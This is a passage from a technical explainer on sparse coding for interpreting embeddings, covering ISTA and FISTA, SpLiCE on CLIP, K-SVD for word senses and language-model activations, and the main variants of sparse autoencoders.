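The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, ISTA, is a simple way to solve the lasso. Starting from a code of zeros, it repeats three operations:

1. Compute the residual r = v − Az.
2. Add to each coefficient a fixed fraction of its atom's dot product with r. The fraction is 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA.
3. Move every coefficient towards zero by λ/L, and set it to zero if it would cross.

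In the example L is 2, so with λ = 0.2 the first pass gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), and all three atoms are active. The coefficient of "tennis" then falls by about 0.016 per pass and takes about two dozen passes to reach zero. After ten passes the code is roughly (0.21, 0.36, 0.78), with an error of 0.24. This is close to the final error of 0.22, but the code still includes "tennis", which the true lasso solution leaves out. The support may therefore still be changing when the error has almost stopped falling.

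FISTA, a faster version of ISTA that Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published in 2009, starts each pass from a point slightly further along the direction of the last move. After t passes, the gap between the current value of the lasso objective and its minimum is at most of order 1/t for ISTA and 1/t² for FISTA. Each pass of either method requires one multiplication by A and one by its transpose, about twice the computation of a matching pursuit step, and a run can take hundreds of passes.

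Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how well FISTA works when the dictionary is correct. They generated sparse codes, multiplied them by a dictionary, and ran FISTA on the results with the same dictionary. For dictionaries of 50 to 10,000 atoms, the recovered coefficients had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true ones. On combinations of features that the competing methods had not seen in training, the correlation was still at least 0.83.

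In their sweeps, recovery began to work at around d = 2k·ln(m/k). By that formula, the earlier example of a million features with 100 active requires about 1,840 dimensions, twice the earlier estimate but still well below 4,096.

However, a good solver can't make up for a bad dictionary. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA on dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders, it recovered the true coefficients no better than the autoencoders' own encoders did, because the learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions.

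The other drawback is the amount of computation required. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), solving for a code separately for each input "does not scale to modern language models", so most work uses a faster learned encoder instead. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) also notes that classical solvers can require a lot of computation, yet it proposes a method of this kind for language models. Still, Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA on activations from Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 atoms, though coding a dataset for an experiment is much easier than coding every token that a large model processes.

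### How the selection rule affects the interpretation

The methods above give several different codes for the same embedding and the same dictionary:

| Method | Tennis | London | Wimbledon | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit, two steps | 0 | 0.16 | 1.4 | 0.12 |
| Matching pursuit, three steps | −0.12 | 0.16 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Basis pursuit | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
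| Lasso, λ = 0.2 | 0 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.22 |
| ISTA stopped after ten passes, λ = 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.24 |

None of these methods returns "tennis" plus "London", although that code is exact and uses only two atoms. A rule that picked the two-atom code with the smallest maximum coefficient would choose it over the other two. Requiring non-negative coefficients would rule out only the code "tennis" plus "Wimbledon", where the coefficient of "tennis" is −1/3. So reading this embedding as "mostly Wimbledon" depends partly on the embedding and partly on favoring atoms that cover a lot at once. Agreement between orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit doesn't show that the reading comes from the embedding alone, since both methods favor such atoms.

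Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) change the selection rule to favor related phrases. In *From Weights to Concepts*, they explain directions in the weights of an image model as combinations of words and short phrases. They start from non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks the phrase with the largest dot product with the residual, adds it to the support, refits with non-negative coefficients and updates the residual. They found that this can select phrases that have little to do with one another, so their method, COMP, adds to each candidate's score λ times its average similarity to the phrases already chosen. With λ = 0.3, the phrases chosen for one direction include "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors" and "scarlet reds".

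We can apply the same rule to (1, 1). After "Wimbledon", the candidate "tennis" scores −0.12 + 0.8λ and "London" scores 0.16 + 0.6λ. At λ = 0.3, "London" still scores higher. Above λ = 1.4, the rule selects "tennis", but the non-negative refit then sets its coefficient to zero, leaving only "Wimbledon". A coherent list is easier to read, but the rule is partly responsible for it, so the coherence is weak evidence that the direction has a single theme.

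### SpLiCE and dictionaries of words

The atoms in most dictionaries have no names. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, use words as atoms instead. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and training brings the embedding of an image close to that of its caption. Words and images therefore share one space, which has 512 dimensions in the version the paper mainly uses. SpLiCE writes an image's embedding as a sparse sum of word embeddings.

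To build the dictionary, they took the most frequent words and two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of images from the web. They removed sexual and other unsafe material, and pruned the list until no two entries had a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also dropped phrases whose embedding was nearly the average of their two words' embeddings. The final dictionary has the 10,000 most common remaining words and the 5,000 most common remaining phrases.

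Pruning removes near-duplicates, but a coherence of 0.9 is still far too high to guarantee unique codes.

CLIP's image and text embeddings also lie in two separate narrow cones. Two random images have an average cosine similarity of around 0.3, and so do two random captions, but an image and a caption average about zero. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average word embedding from each word embedding, then rescale them to length 1. After this step, all three averages are zero. To check that centring doesn't remove much content, they decomposed the average image embedding and got words such as "flickr" and "posed", which describe photographs in general.

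SpLiCE allows only non-negative coefficients. CLIP's geometry doesn't support reading a negative amount of "hot" as "cold". Across 71 pairs of antonyms, the average cosine similarity was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after it, whereas vectors pointing in opposite directions would have a similarity of −1. Allowing negative coefficients improved the reconstruction slightly, but the selected words matched human captions less well.

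SpLiCE's stated goal is to find the fewest words that reach a given cosine similarity with the image, which is the second form of the problem at the start of this section. In practice, it solves a non-negative lasso. The researchers recommend about 10 to 30 active concepts, partly because an earlier study found that people best understand explanations with fewer than 32 concepts.

### Does CLIP add concepts together?

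SpLiCE depends on CLIP representing a scene as the sum of its parts. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing one image in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right. They then looked for the weighted sum of the two original embeddings that came closest to the embedding of the combined image. If CLIP averages its inputs, both weights should be about 0.5.

For ImageNet photographs, the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, and the cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the true embedding was 0.76. Results for two other image datasets were almost the same. For pairs of joined captions, the similarity was 0.88.

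The weights fit the hypothesis well, but the similarities fit it only moderately. At a cosine similarity of 0.76, about 42% of the embedding's squared length lies outside the span of the two original embeddings. Some of the agreement may come from the embeddings lying in a narrow cone. If all pairs of images had a similarity of 0.3, an unrelated third image would score about 0.37 on this test. The measured 0.76 is well above that, so CLIP's image embeddings seem to be partly additive. But the test covers only two separate images side by side, not properties such as colour and shape that belong to one object.

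### High accuracy, low similarity

Bhalla and colleagues tested how much information the codes keep by rebuilding CLIP's embeddings from them and using the rebuilt versions for zero-shot classification. Here CLIP compares an image with a phrase for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and chooses the class whose phrase is closest. With 20 to 35 active concepts, accuracy fell from 67% to 66% on the scene dataset SUN397 and stayed at 96% on the object dataset STL10. It fell from 90% to 86% on Caltech101 and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007.

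The embeddings rebuilt from words were not very similar to the originals. Their cosine similarity was often no higher than that of embeddings rebuilt from 15,000 random directions, even though the words gave much higher accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that CLIP stores both the meaning of an image and details that carry no meaning, and that words capture only the meaning.

This explanation may be partly right, but the test may also be lenient. Zero-shot classification uses only the dot products between an image and the class names. With 100 classes, these depend on at most 100 of CLIP's 512 dimensions, so a code can lose everything else without changing any predictions. The test also favours a dictionary of words, because the class names are text embeddings too and many of them are probably close to dictionary entries. Accuracy suffers where they aren't. ImageNet has classes such as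 "red-breasted merganser" that one or two common words can't easily describe, and adding the class names to the dictionary improved results there considerably.

Later tests suggest that SpLiCE's codes lose some meaning along with any noise. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that SpLiCE reduced CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 61.9% to 42.9%. SpLiCE also reduced how often CLIP's first choice of caption for an image was correct, from 67.2% to 36.4% on Flickr30k and from 51.9% to 32.3% on COCO. Matching captions tests meaning and requires more detail than naming an image's class, so a loss of noise alone would not explain these drops.

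Using more concepts closes the gap in accuracy. With 512 active concepts, Bhalla and colleagues matched or slightly exceeded CLIP's accuracy on all three datasets. But the embedding also has 512 dimensions, so that code isn't sparse in any useful sense. Similarly, Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, needed about 450 words from a dictionary of 10,000 to reach a cosine similarity of 0.98 for text embeddings, and they acknowledge that this is not a concise explanation.

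### What SpLiCE found in CIFAR100

SpLiCE can also summarise a whole dataset. Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the images in the "woman" and "man" classes of CIFAR100, a standard set of small labelled pictures, and combined the codes within each class. Two of the ten most common concepts for "woman" were "swimwear" and "bra". For "man", the only clothing concepts in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers then checked the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed them in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

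This is good evidence that the method is useful, because the pattern is visible in the pictures whether or not the codes are unique. SpLiCE was needed only to find where to look, and it required no clothing labels or additional training.

They also tested whether a concept's coefficient controls the information its name suggests. When they set "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in the codes of celebrity photographs, zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%. So the coefficients carry information about glasses in particular. But 69% may be better than chance, in which case other words carry some of the same information.

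### When words replace one another

Kamiya and colleagues point out that related words can replace one another in a lasso solution, so similar reconstructions can have different supports. This is the main weakness of interpreting words individually, and it occurs in the Wimbledon example.

Kamiya and colleagues used SpLiCE to study prompt learning, which replaces the words "A photo of a" with vectors that training adjusts to improve classification. On average across 11 datasets, only 1.6 of the ten highest-ranked words for a class stayed in the top ten after prompt learning. For "Annual Crop Land", a class of satellite images, "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top 100, while "defend" and "baseman" entered the top ten. The change could come from the prompts, from instability in the decomposition, or from both, so the researchers do not conclude that the model learned strange associations.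 Their dictionary also contains misspellings and has few terms for satellite images.

Peirone and colleagues try to reduce this kind of instability with a method called GRACE. It measures the similarity between an image and every concept, uses a small network to reduce the influence of irrelevant concepts, and converts the results into positive weights that sum to 1, so it doesn't have to solve a separate problem for each image. Training rewards weights that preserve the similarities between different images, and pushes most of them close to zero. Strictly, these codes have no bound on sparsity, because the formula never gives a weight of exactly zero.

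GRACE kept more of CLIP's ImageNet accuracy than SpLiCE, 48.0% against 42.9%. In another test, people rated how similar pairs of videos were. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the measure based on GRACE's weights, 0.51 with the one based on SpLiCE's, and 0.52 with the original model's own score. SpLiCE's codes therefore matched human judgments of similarity about as well as the original embeddings did, even though they reconstruct those embeddings poorly.

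### Named and learned atoms

Instead of choosing words in advance, one can learn the directions from data. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for this with a theorem in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*. If no combination of a fixed vocabulary can come within δ of the true concept directions, the reconstruction error is at least δ times a measure of how strongly those concepts appear in the data.

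The theorem is correct, but it probably doesn't explain SpLiCE's errors. The 15,000 words probably span all 512 dimensions, and if they do, some combination of them matches any direction exactly and the bound is zero. SpLiCE's errors come from allowing only a few words with non-negative coefficients, restrictions the theorem doesn't cover.

Their experiment is more persuasive. They found the main directions of variation in CLIP's image embeddings and rotated them so that each image has a few large coefficients and many small ones. With similar numbers of concepts, this gave much more accurate reconstructions than SpLiCE. (The rotation itself makes no difference to accuracy, since it cancels out in the reconstruction. Its purpose is to make the directions easier to interpret.)

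But learned directions still have to be named, so Zhao and colleagues looked up the closest entries to each one in a list of text descriptions. For a direction they chose by hand as an example, these were sensible descriptions of butterflies feeding on flowers. For one they picked at random, which they describe as showing screws, the descriptions mentioned drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a screwdriver set.

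Named atoms avoid this step, but a name can be misleading. In SpLiCE, "doll" is the seventh most common concept for ImageNet's "kimono" class, though every picture shows a real person. In GRACE, "casio g" responds to many devices with digital displays. The text encoder places each atom according to its name, which doesn't always describe what the images that use the atom have in common.

A dictionary of words also requires a model that embeds text in the same space as its other inputs. Some models besides CLIP do this, and *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) applies SpLiCE to embeddings of geographic locations. The residual stream of a language model has no such ready-made dictionary. Even for images, *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) decomposes the image embeddings directly and uses text only for provisional labels and interpretation.

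Bhalla and colleagues compared their dictionary of words with one of the same size learned from images. On the tasks they tested, the words gave higher zero-shot accuracy, and better retrieval when codes were very sparse. With more than 30 active atoms, the learned dictionary was slightly better at finding the image that matches a caption. Words therefore seem a good choice for describing an image briefly, and learned atoms for reconstructing it accurately.

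The two kinds of atoms can also be used together. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, note that methods of both kinds usually build embeddings from non-negative combinations of directions, which form a cone. They propose testing a learned dictionary by checking whether a few of its atoms can rebuild concept directions that come from human labels. If they can, that is some evidence that the dictionary has found meaningful structure. A failure is harder to interpret, because the problem may be the human concepts, which reflect the choices of the people who defined them and may not match the categories the model uses.

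## Learning the directions by alternating optimisation

When no dictionary is given, researchers have to learn the atoms from the embeddings themselves. Dictionary learning looks for the m atoms that allow the most accurate k-sparse codes across a large set of embeddings. It minimises the total squared error

Σ ‖v − Az(v)‖²

over both the dictionary A and the codes z(v), where the sum runs over every embedding v in the data. Each code can have at most k non-zero coefficients, and each atom must have length 1.

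Solving for the atoms and the codes together is NP-hard, so most methods alternate between two easier problems:

1. Keep the atoms fixed and find a sparse code for each embedding, using matching pursuit, the lasso or another solver.
2. Keep the codes fixed and change the atoms to reduce the error.

The procedure usually starts from random atoms and repeats both steps until the error stops falling. If each step found its exact optimum, the error would never rise. In practice the sparse codes are approximate, so it can. Even with exact codes, the procedure can stop at a dictionary that neither step can improve, although a better one exists, so the result can depend on the starting atoms.

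### Why the atoms have a fixed length

Many methods replace the limit on the number of non-zero coefficients with an L1 penalty. These methods must also limit the length of the atoms, because otherwise rescaling the atoms and coefficients can bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without making any code sparser. For example, multiplying every atom by 10 and dividing every coefficient by 10 leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the penalty to a tenth.

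Limiting only the combined size of all the atoms isn't enough either. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) point out in *K-SVD* that shorter atoms then need larger coefficients, so the penalty discourages the use of those atoms.

With a strict limit of k non-zero coefficients, rescaling an atom and adjusting its coefficients to compensate changes neither the error nor the count. Fixing the atoms' length therefore only selects one of many equivalent dictionaries, but it makes coefficients comparable between atoms. The order of the atoms remains arbitrary, and so do their signs if coefficients can be negative.

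### Updating one atom at a time

An older algorithm, the method of optimal directions, updates all the atoms at once. If V holds the embeddings as columns and Z holds their codes, least squares gives A = VZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹, and the method then rescales each atom to length 1. K-SVD instead updates the atoms one by one, and adjusts each atom's coefficients at the same time. For atom j, it works as follows:

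1. Collect the embeddings whose codes use atom j.
2. Subtract the contributions of all the other atoms from each of these embeddings. The remainder is the part that atom j has to explain.
3. Put the remainders in the columns of a matrix E, and find the unit vector a and the list of coefficients c for which the product acᵀ is closest to E.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) of E solves the last step exactly. The new atom is the first left singular vector, and the new coefficients are the first right singular vector times the largest singular value. The atom now lies along the line through the origin that best fits the remainders.

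For example, suppose two embeddings use the atom (1, 0) and their remainders are (2, 1) and (1, 2). The best coefficients for this atom are 2 and 1, which leave a total squared error of 1 + 4 = 5. K-SVD rotates the atom to (0.71, 0.71) and gives both embeddings a coefficient of 2.12, which reduces the squared error to 1.

E has to exclude embeddings that don't use the atom, because otherwise the SVD would usually give them non-zero coefficients too, and their codes would stop being sparse. After each update, K-SVD moves on to the next atom, using the new versions of the atoms it has already changed.

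### With one atom per embedding, this is clustering

When k = 1, each embedding uses a single atom, so the atoms divide the embeddings into groups. The best coefficient for a unit atom a is the dot product ⟨v, a⟩, which leaves a squared error of ‖v‖² − ⟨v, a⟩². The error is therefore smallest for the atom whose dot product with v has the largest absolute value. There are no contributions from other atoms to subtract, so the update fits a line through the origin to each group.

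If every coefficient had to equal 1 and the atoms could have any length, the same two steps would be k-means, the standard clustering algorithm. The first step would assign each embedding to its nearest centre, and the second would move each centre to the mean of its group. When the coefficients can vary, the method groups embeddings by direction instead of position. A single atom can fit both (1, 0) and (10, 0) perfectly, whereas k-means may well separate them. With signed coefficients, the same atom would also fit (−1, 0).

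A larger k allows the groups to overlap. This suits words, since a word with several meanings belongs in several groups.

### Word senses

"Tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, but word2vec and GloVe, two standard methods of training word vectors, give it only one vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for the separate senses:

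v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃) + …

The weights are non-negative. The vector v(tie₁) is what training would produce if someone labelled every use of "tie" by its sense and treated each sense as a separate word.

Their argument starts from a simple model of how text arises. Each point in a text has a topic vector c, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The topic generates a short window of words independently, choosing each word w with probability proportional to exp(c · v(w)). Words whose vectors point in the direction of c are therefore more likely.

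Suppose we know that a window contains the word w and want the expected topic. There are two ways to compute it. From w alone, the answer is a fixed linear function of v(w). We can also estimate the topic from all the words in a window and then average over every window that contains w, which gives a fixed linear function of u(w), the average vector of the words in those windows. The two answers must agree, so

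v(w) ≈ Tu(w),

where the matrix T is the same for every word.

The claim about senses follows because the average over all uses of a word is a weighted average of the averages for each sense. If 70% of the uses of "tie" refer to clothing and 30% to drawn matches, then u(tie) is 0.7 times the average for clothing plus 0.3 times the average for matches. Applying T preserves these weights, so v(tie) ≈ 0.7v(tie₁) + 0.3v(tie₂). A rare sense therefore contributes little to the vector and is hard to recover from it.

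The model ignores word order and much else, but its main prediction fits real word vectors well. Arora and colleagues estimated T from two thirds of the words and used it to predict the GloVe vectors of the rest. The predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.96 with the real vectors, compared with about 0.58 for the averages without T.

### Testing the sum with invented words

To test the weighted sum directly, the researchers needed words whose sense vectors they already knew. They picked random pairs of words and replaced both words in each pair with a single invented word throughout the text, so that each invented word had two known "senses". They then trained vectors for the invented words while keeping the other vectors fixed.

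With 10 or 1,000 pairs, the trained GloVe vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted sums. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was still 0.77. A different type of word vector did worse, with a similarity of 0.72 at 1,000 pairs.

These results support the claim as an approximation. Even at a similarity of 0.91, about 17% of the vector's squared length lies outside the predicted direction. Random pairs also differ from real senses, which are often related.

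For real words, the researchers built a vector for each sense from its definition and example sentences in WordNet, a dictionary database. The cosine similarity between a word's vector and the closest combination of its sense vectors averaged 0.72 to 0.76. In 300 dimensions, the similarity between a random vector and the closest combination of three random sense vectors would be about 0.1.

### Two thousand atoms, five per word

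Infinitely many weighted sums give the vector v(tie), so knowing that it is a weighted sum doesn't reveal the word's senses. Arora and colleagues resolved this by requiring all words to share one dictionary of a few thousand atoms. The same clothing atom can then appear in the sums for "shoe", "jacket" and "tie".

They ran K-SVD on 300-dimensional vectors trained on Wikipedia, with about 2,000 atoms and at most five per word. To choose the number of atoms, they repeated the procedure from different random starts and found that many atoms from one run had a very close match in another. Merging the duplicates left about 2,000. They discarded around 100 atoms that had no nearby words or appeared in the codes of very many words.

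The words nearest to an atom indicate its meaning. These are the five atoms for "tie":

| Nearest words | Apparent topic |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | clothing |
| season, teams, winning | sports leagues |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | football scores |
| wires, cables, wiring | electrical wiring |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | opera |

Two of the atoms cover much the same sense, and the opera atom is a mistake. Arora and colleagues note that the last atom or two are often wrong.

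A larger k adds more such mistakes. The atoms in one word's code usually point in different directions, so the squares of their coefficients add up to roughly the squared length of the word's vector. Allowing more coefficients forces some to be small, and small ones are hard to distinguish from noise. Even a random vector in 300 dimensions would have a dot product of about 0.2 times its length with the best-matching of 2,000 random atoms. The researchers also tried letting k vary between words, for example with their frequency, but a fixed limit of five worked just as well.

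They then compared the method with people on a test they called a police lineup. It used 200 words with 704 senses in total, and each sense was described by eight related words. For one sense of "bat", these included "nocturnal", "wing" and "cave". For each word, the method had to pick the true senses from a list of 20, the rest of which belonged to other words. When it chose four, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses. Guessing would give about 18% and 20%.

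Graduate students who weren't native speakers of English did about as well as the method. But the method scored each candidate with both the atoms and the word's original vector, because 2,000 atoms are too few to distinguish all the senses in English. The result shows that word vectors contain information about senses, but it doesn't show how much of that information the atoms capture by themselves.

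### From words to sentences

Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, applied K-SVD to 500-dimensional sentence embeddings, again using 2,000 atoms. They measured the similarity among the top-scoring sentences for each coordinate, with higher scores meaning greater similarity. For image captions, random pairs scored −3.12, the original coordinates −3.00 and the K-SVD atoms −2.86. Captions with related subjects usually scored between −2.8 and −2.2, so the average atom fell just short of this range. Networks they trained to produce sparse codes from the start showed clearer patterns.

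### One dictionary for all the layers of a transformer

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied dictionary learning to the hidden-layer embeddings of BERT, a language model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They learned a single dictionary for all the layers. They expected a direction that appears in one layer to persist in later ones, because layers add to a shared residual stream.

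The method is non-negative sparse coding. It takes 200 vectors at a time, finds their codes with FISTA under an L1 penalty, and then makes one small update to the dictionary. Vectors for common words such as "the" get less weight, which stops them from dominating the dictionary. Training took 200,000 updates and about two days on one consumer graphics card.

Yun and colleagues averaged each atom's 1,000 largest coefficients in each layer to see where the atom matters. Atoms that peaked in the early layers usually represented one meaning of one word. For example, one atom responded to several senses of "left" at the input, but by layer 4 its strongest responses were all to the verb, as in "the church left".

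A classifier using only this atom's coefficient in layer 4 identified whether "left" was a verb with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3%. This is good evidence that the atom separates the two uses, but the comparison favours the classifier because the researchers fitted it to this one word, while the BERT tagger has to handle every word.

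Atoms that peaked after layer 6 tended to respond to patterns in phrases or sentences. One responded to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its top 200 examples in layers 4 and 6 fitted this description, compared with 64.5% in layer 8 and 95.5% in layer 10. Other atoms responded to longer stretches of text, including repeated passages and the opening of a biography. The researchers couldn't separate these from the phrase patterns using the layer averages, so they sorted them by hand.

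They also checked some of their labels by editing the text. An atom they labelled "consecutive adjectives" had a coefficient of 9.5 on a phrase that described an album as "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". Removing three of the adjectives reduced the coefficient only to 7.8, while replacing the adjectives with neutral ones such as "natural" and "electronic" reduced it to 6.2. If the atom detected only lists of adjectives, the neutral list should have scored higher than the shortened one, so the atom probably responds at least partly to the language of reviews.

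### K-SVD on millions of embeddings

K-SVD is still in use. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies it to image embeddings from an aircraft landing system. Until recently, K-SVD was far too slow for the large datasets that language models produce.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, made K-SVD much faster with three main changes. They compute the dot products between all pairs of atoms, and between atoms and embeddings, in advance, so each step of matching pursuit needs only a search and a vector addition. They update many atoms in parallel, and they use a new batch of data in each round, typically 65,536 embeddings, instead of the whole set. Training on 2.6 million embeddings from Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 atoms and k = 20, took about 8 minutes on a large server. They estimate that ordinary K-SVD would have taken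 over 30 days.

The resulting dictionaries did about as well as those of sparse autoencoders on most of the six measures in SAEBench, a standard set of tests. The main exception was that written descriptions of their atoms were worse at predicting where the atoms are active. Valentin and colleagues suspect that coherence, the similarity between atoms, caused this. With 4,096 atoms, K-SVD produced many near-duplicates with a cosine similarity close to 1, especially when k was small. Fitting the atoms in successive groups, each to what the earlier groups had left unexplained, reduced the duplication and improved the descriptions. With 16,384 atoms there was less duplication to begin with, and grouping did not clearly help.

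They also applied the method to 1.3 million image embeddings from DINOv2, a vision model, using 4,096 atoms. To compare only the dictionaries learned by K-SVD and an autoencoder, they used matching pursuit to code the embeddings with each. At k = 32, explained variance for the larger DINOv2 model was 0.817 with K-SVD's dictionary and 0.794 with the autoencoder's. But a single coefficient identified an image's class more accurately with the autoencoder's dictionary (93.2%) than with K-SVD's (89.3%). About half of the K-SVD coefficients were negative, so K-SVD's better reconstruction may come partly from using each atom in both directions.

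An earlier paper, *Finding Monosemantic Subspaces and Human-Compatible Interpretations in Vision Transformers through Sparse Coding* (Valentin, Sindhwani and colleagues, 2025), reported a much larger advantage. Batch K-SVD recovered about two thirds of the signal in CLIP embeddings, while an autoencoder recovered only one sixth. The two papers used different models and data, but the small gap in the later one suggests that the earlier autoencoder was a weak baseline.

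### What limits the scale

Computation is the most obvious limit, because the codes have to be recomputed as the atoms change. Barin-Pacela and colleagues alternated between FISTA and dictionary updates on activations from Pythia-70M (2,048 atoms) and Gemma 2 2B (16,384 atoms). They used 200 FISTA passes per embedding to evaluate the dictionaries. For Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, this takes about 15 billion multiplications per embedding, roughly 400 times as many as multiplying the embedding by the dictionary once.

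Across eight text datasets, classifiers trained on the Gemma codes averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for classifiers trained on the original activations. This shows that the codes kept the information these tasks need, but not that individual atoms are meaningful.

Matching pursuit is much faster, and Valentin and colleagues usually needed less than a millisecond per embedding. But their method stores the dot products between all pairs of atoms, so its memory use grows with the square of the dictionary's size. For 131,072 atoms, these dot products alone would take up about 69 gigabytes.

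The amount of data needed may grow just as fast. Valentin and colleagues cite a theoretical lower bound on the number of examples needed to identify a dictionary, which grows with the square of the number of atoms. By that rule, going from 4,096 to 131,072 atoms would take about 1,000 times as much data. In their own experiments, the error levelled off after about 1.3 million embeddings with both 4,096 and 16,384 atoms, though a stable error doesn't show that the atoms are correct.

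Barin-Pacela and colleagues checked this on artificial data, where they knew the true atoms. With 100 atoms, about 1,000 examples were enough for the FISTA-based method to recover coefficients that correlated at about 0.98 with the true ones. In a separate test with 10,000 atoms, the correlation fell to about 0.3, even though FISTA still worked well when given the true dictionary. At that size the alternation was learning the wrong atoms, so a faster solver would not be enough by itself.

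## Sparse autoencoders and how they enforce the bound

Solving for each code separately with FISTA takes hundreds of multiplications by the dictionary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs little more than one to find a code. Its encoder predicts the code for an embedding v in a single pass:

z = σ(W(v − b) + c).

Its decoder then rebuilds the embedding from the code:

v̂ = Az + b.

W is an m × d matrix, and b and c are lists of learned offsets. The expression W(v − b) + c gives one number, the pre-activation, for each of the m latents. The activation function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder matrix A is the dictionary. Training adjusts W, A, b and c together, in small steps that reduce the squared error ‖v − v̂‖². Training usually takes a lot of data; *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), for example, used the embeddings of 500 million tokens.

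We can trace one embedding through an autoencoder with the three atoms a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.8, 0.6). The embedding v = (1.6, 1.2) equals 2a₃, so the code we want is (0, 0, 2). We set the offsets to zero and let each row of W equal one atom, a common starting point for training. The pre-activations are then the dot products of v with the atoms, which are 1.6, 1.2 and 2.

The simplest choice of σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. None of the pre-activations are negative, so the code is (1.6, 1.2, 2) and the reconstruction is (3.2, 2.4), twice the embedding. Setting every entry of c to −1.6 lowers the pre-activations to 0, −0.4 and 0.4. The code is then (0, 0, 0.4), which uses only the right atom, but with a fifth of the right coefficient.

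Larger encoder weights can correct this, but only for one value of the coefficient. With weights five times as large and an offset of −8, the embedding 2a₃ gets the correct code, but 3a₃ gets a coefficient of 7 for a₃ instead of 3. A better solution is to choose which latents are active and keep their values unchanged. With the original weights, keeping only the largest pre-activation for 2a₃ gives (0, 0, 2), as does keeping only pre-activations above 1.8.

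The main variants of the sparse autoencoder limit different things:

| Variant | Which latents stay active | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | those with a positive pre-activation | the sum of the coefficients, through a penalty |
| TopK | the k largest for each embedding | the number active on every input |
| BatchTopK | the Bk largest in a batch of B embeddings | the average number active in the batch |
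| JumpReLU | those above a learned threshold for each latent | the number active, through a penalty |
| Matryoshka | depends on the variant it is combined with | nothing by itself |

### The L1 penalty

The first sparse autoencoders for language models used ReLU and added an L1 penalty to the squared error:

‖v − v̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

As in dictionary learning, making the atoms longer and the coefficients smaller lowers the penalty without making the representation sparser. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) prevented this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* by multiplying each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its atom. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

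That average resulted from training. Because λ controls sparsity only indirectly, researchers who want a particular L0 have to try several values of λ. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used six values for its ReLU autoencoders, but specified 80 or 160 active latents directly for other variants.

The L1 penalty also makes coefficients too small, as it does in the lasso. Suppose an embedding contains an amount s of one atom and no other atom. The autoencoder then does best by choosing the coefficient z that minimises (s − z)² + λz, which is z = s − λ/2. Every active coefficient is therefore too small by λ/2, regardless of its size.

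Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured this shrinkage in trained autoencoders. They kept the dictionary and the choice of active latents fixed, and looked for the non-negative coefficients that gave the smallest error. The best coefficients were larger on average than the encoder's own for ReLU autoencoders, as expected from shrinkage, but not for autoencoders without the penalty. Using the best coefficients closed only part of the gap in error between the two kinds, so the ReLU autoencoders probably also had worse atoms or chose worse latents.

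### TopK

TopK, which Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed in 2013, needs no penalty. It keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W(v − b)).

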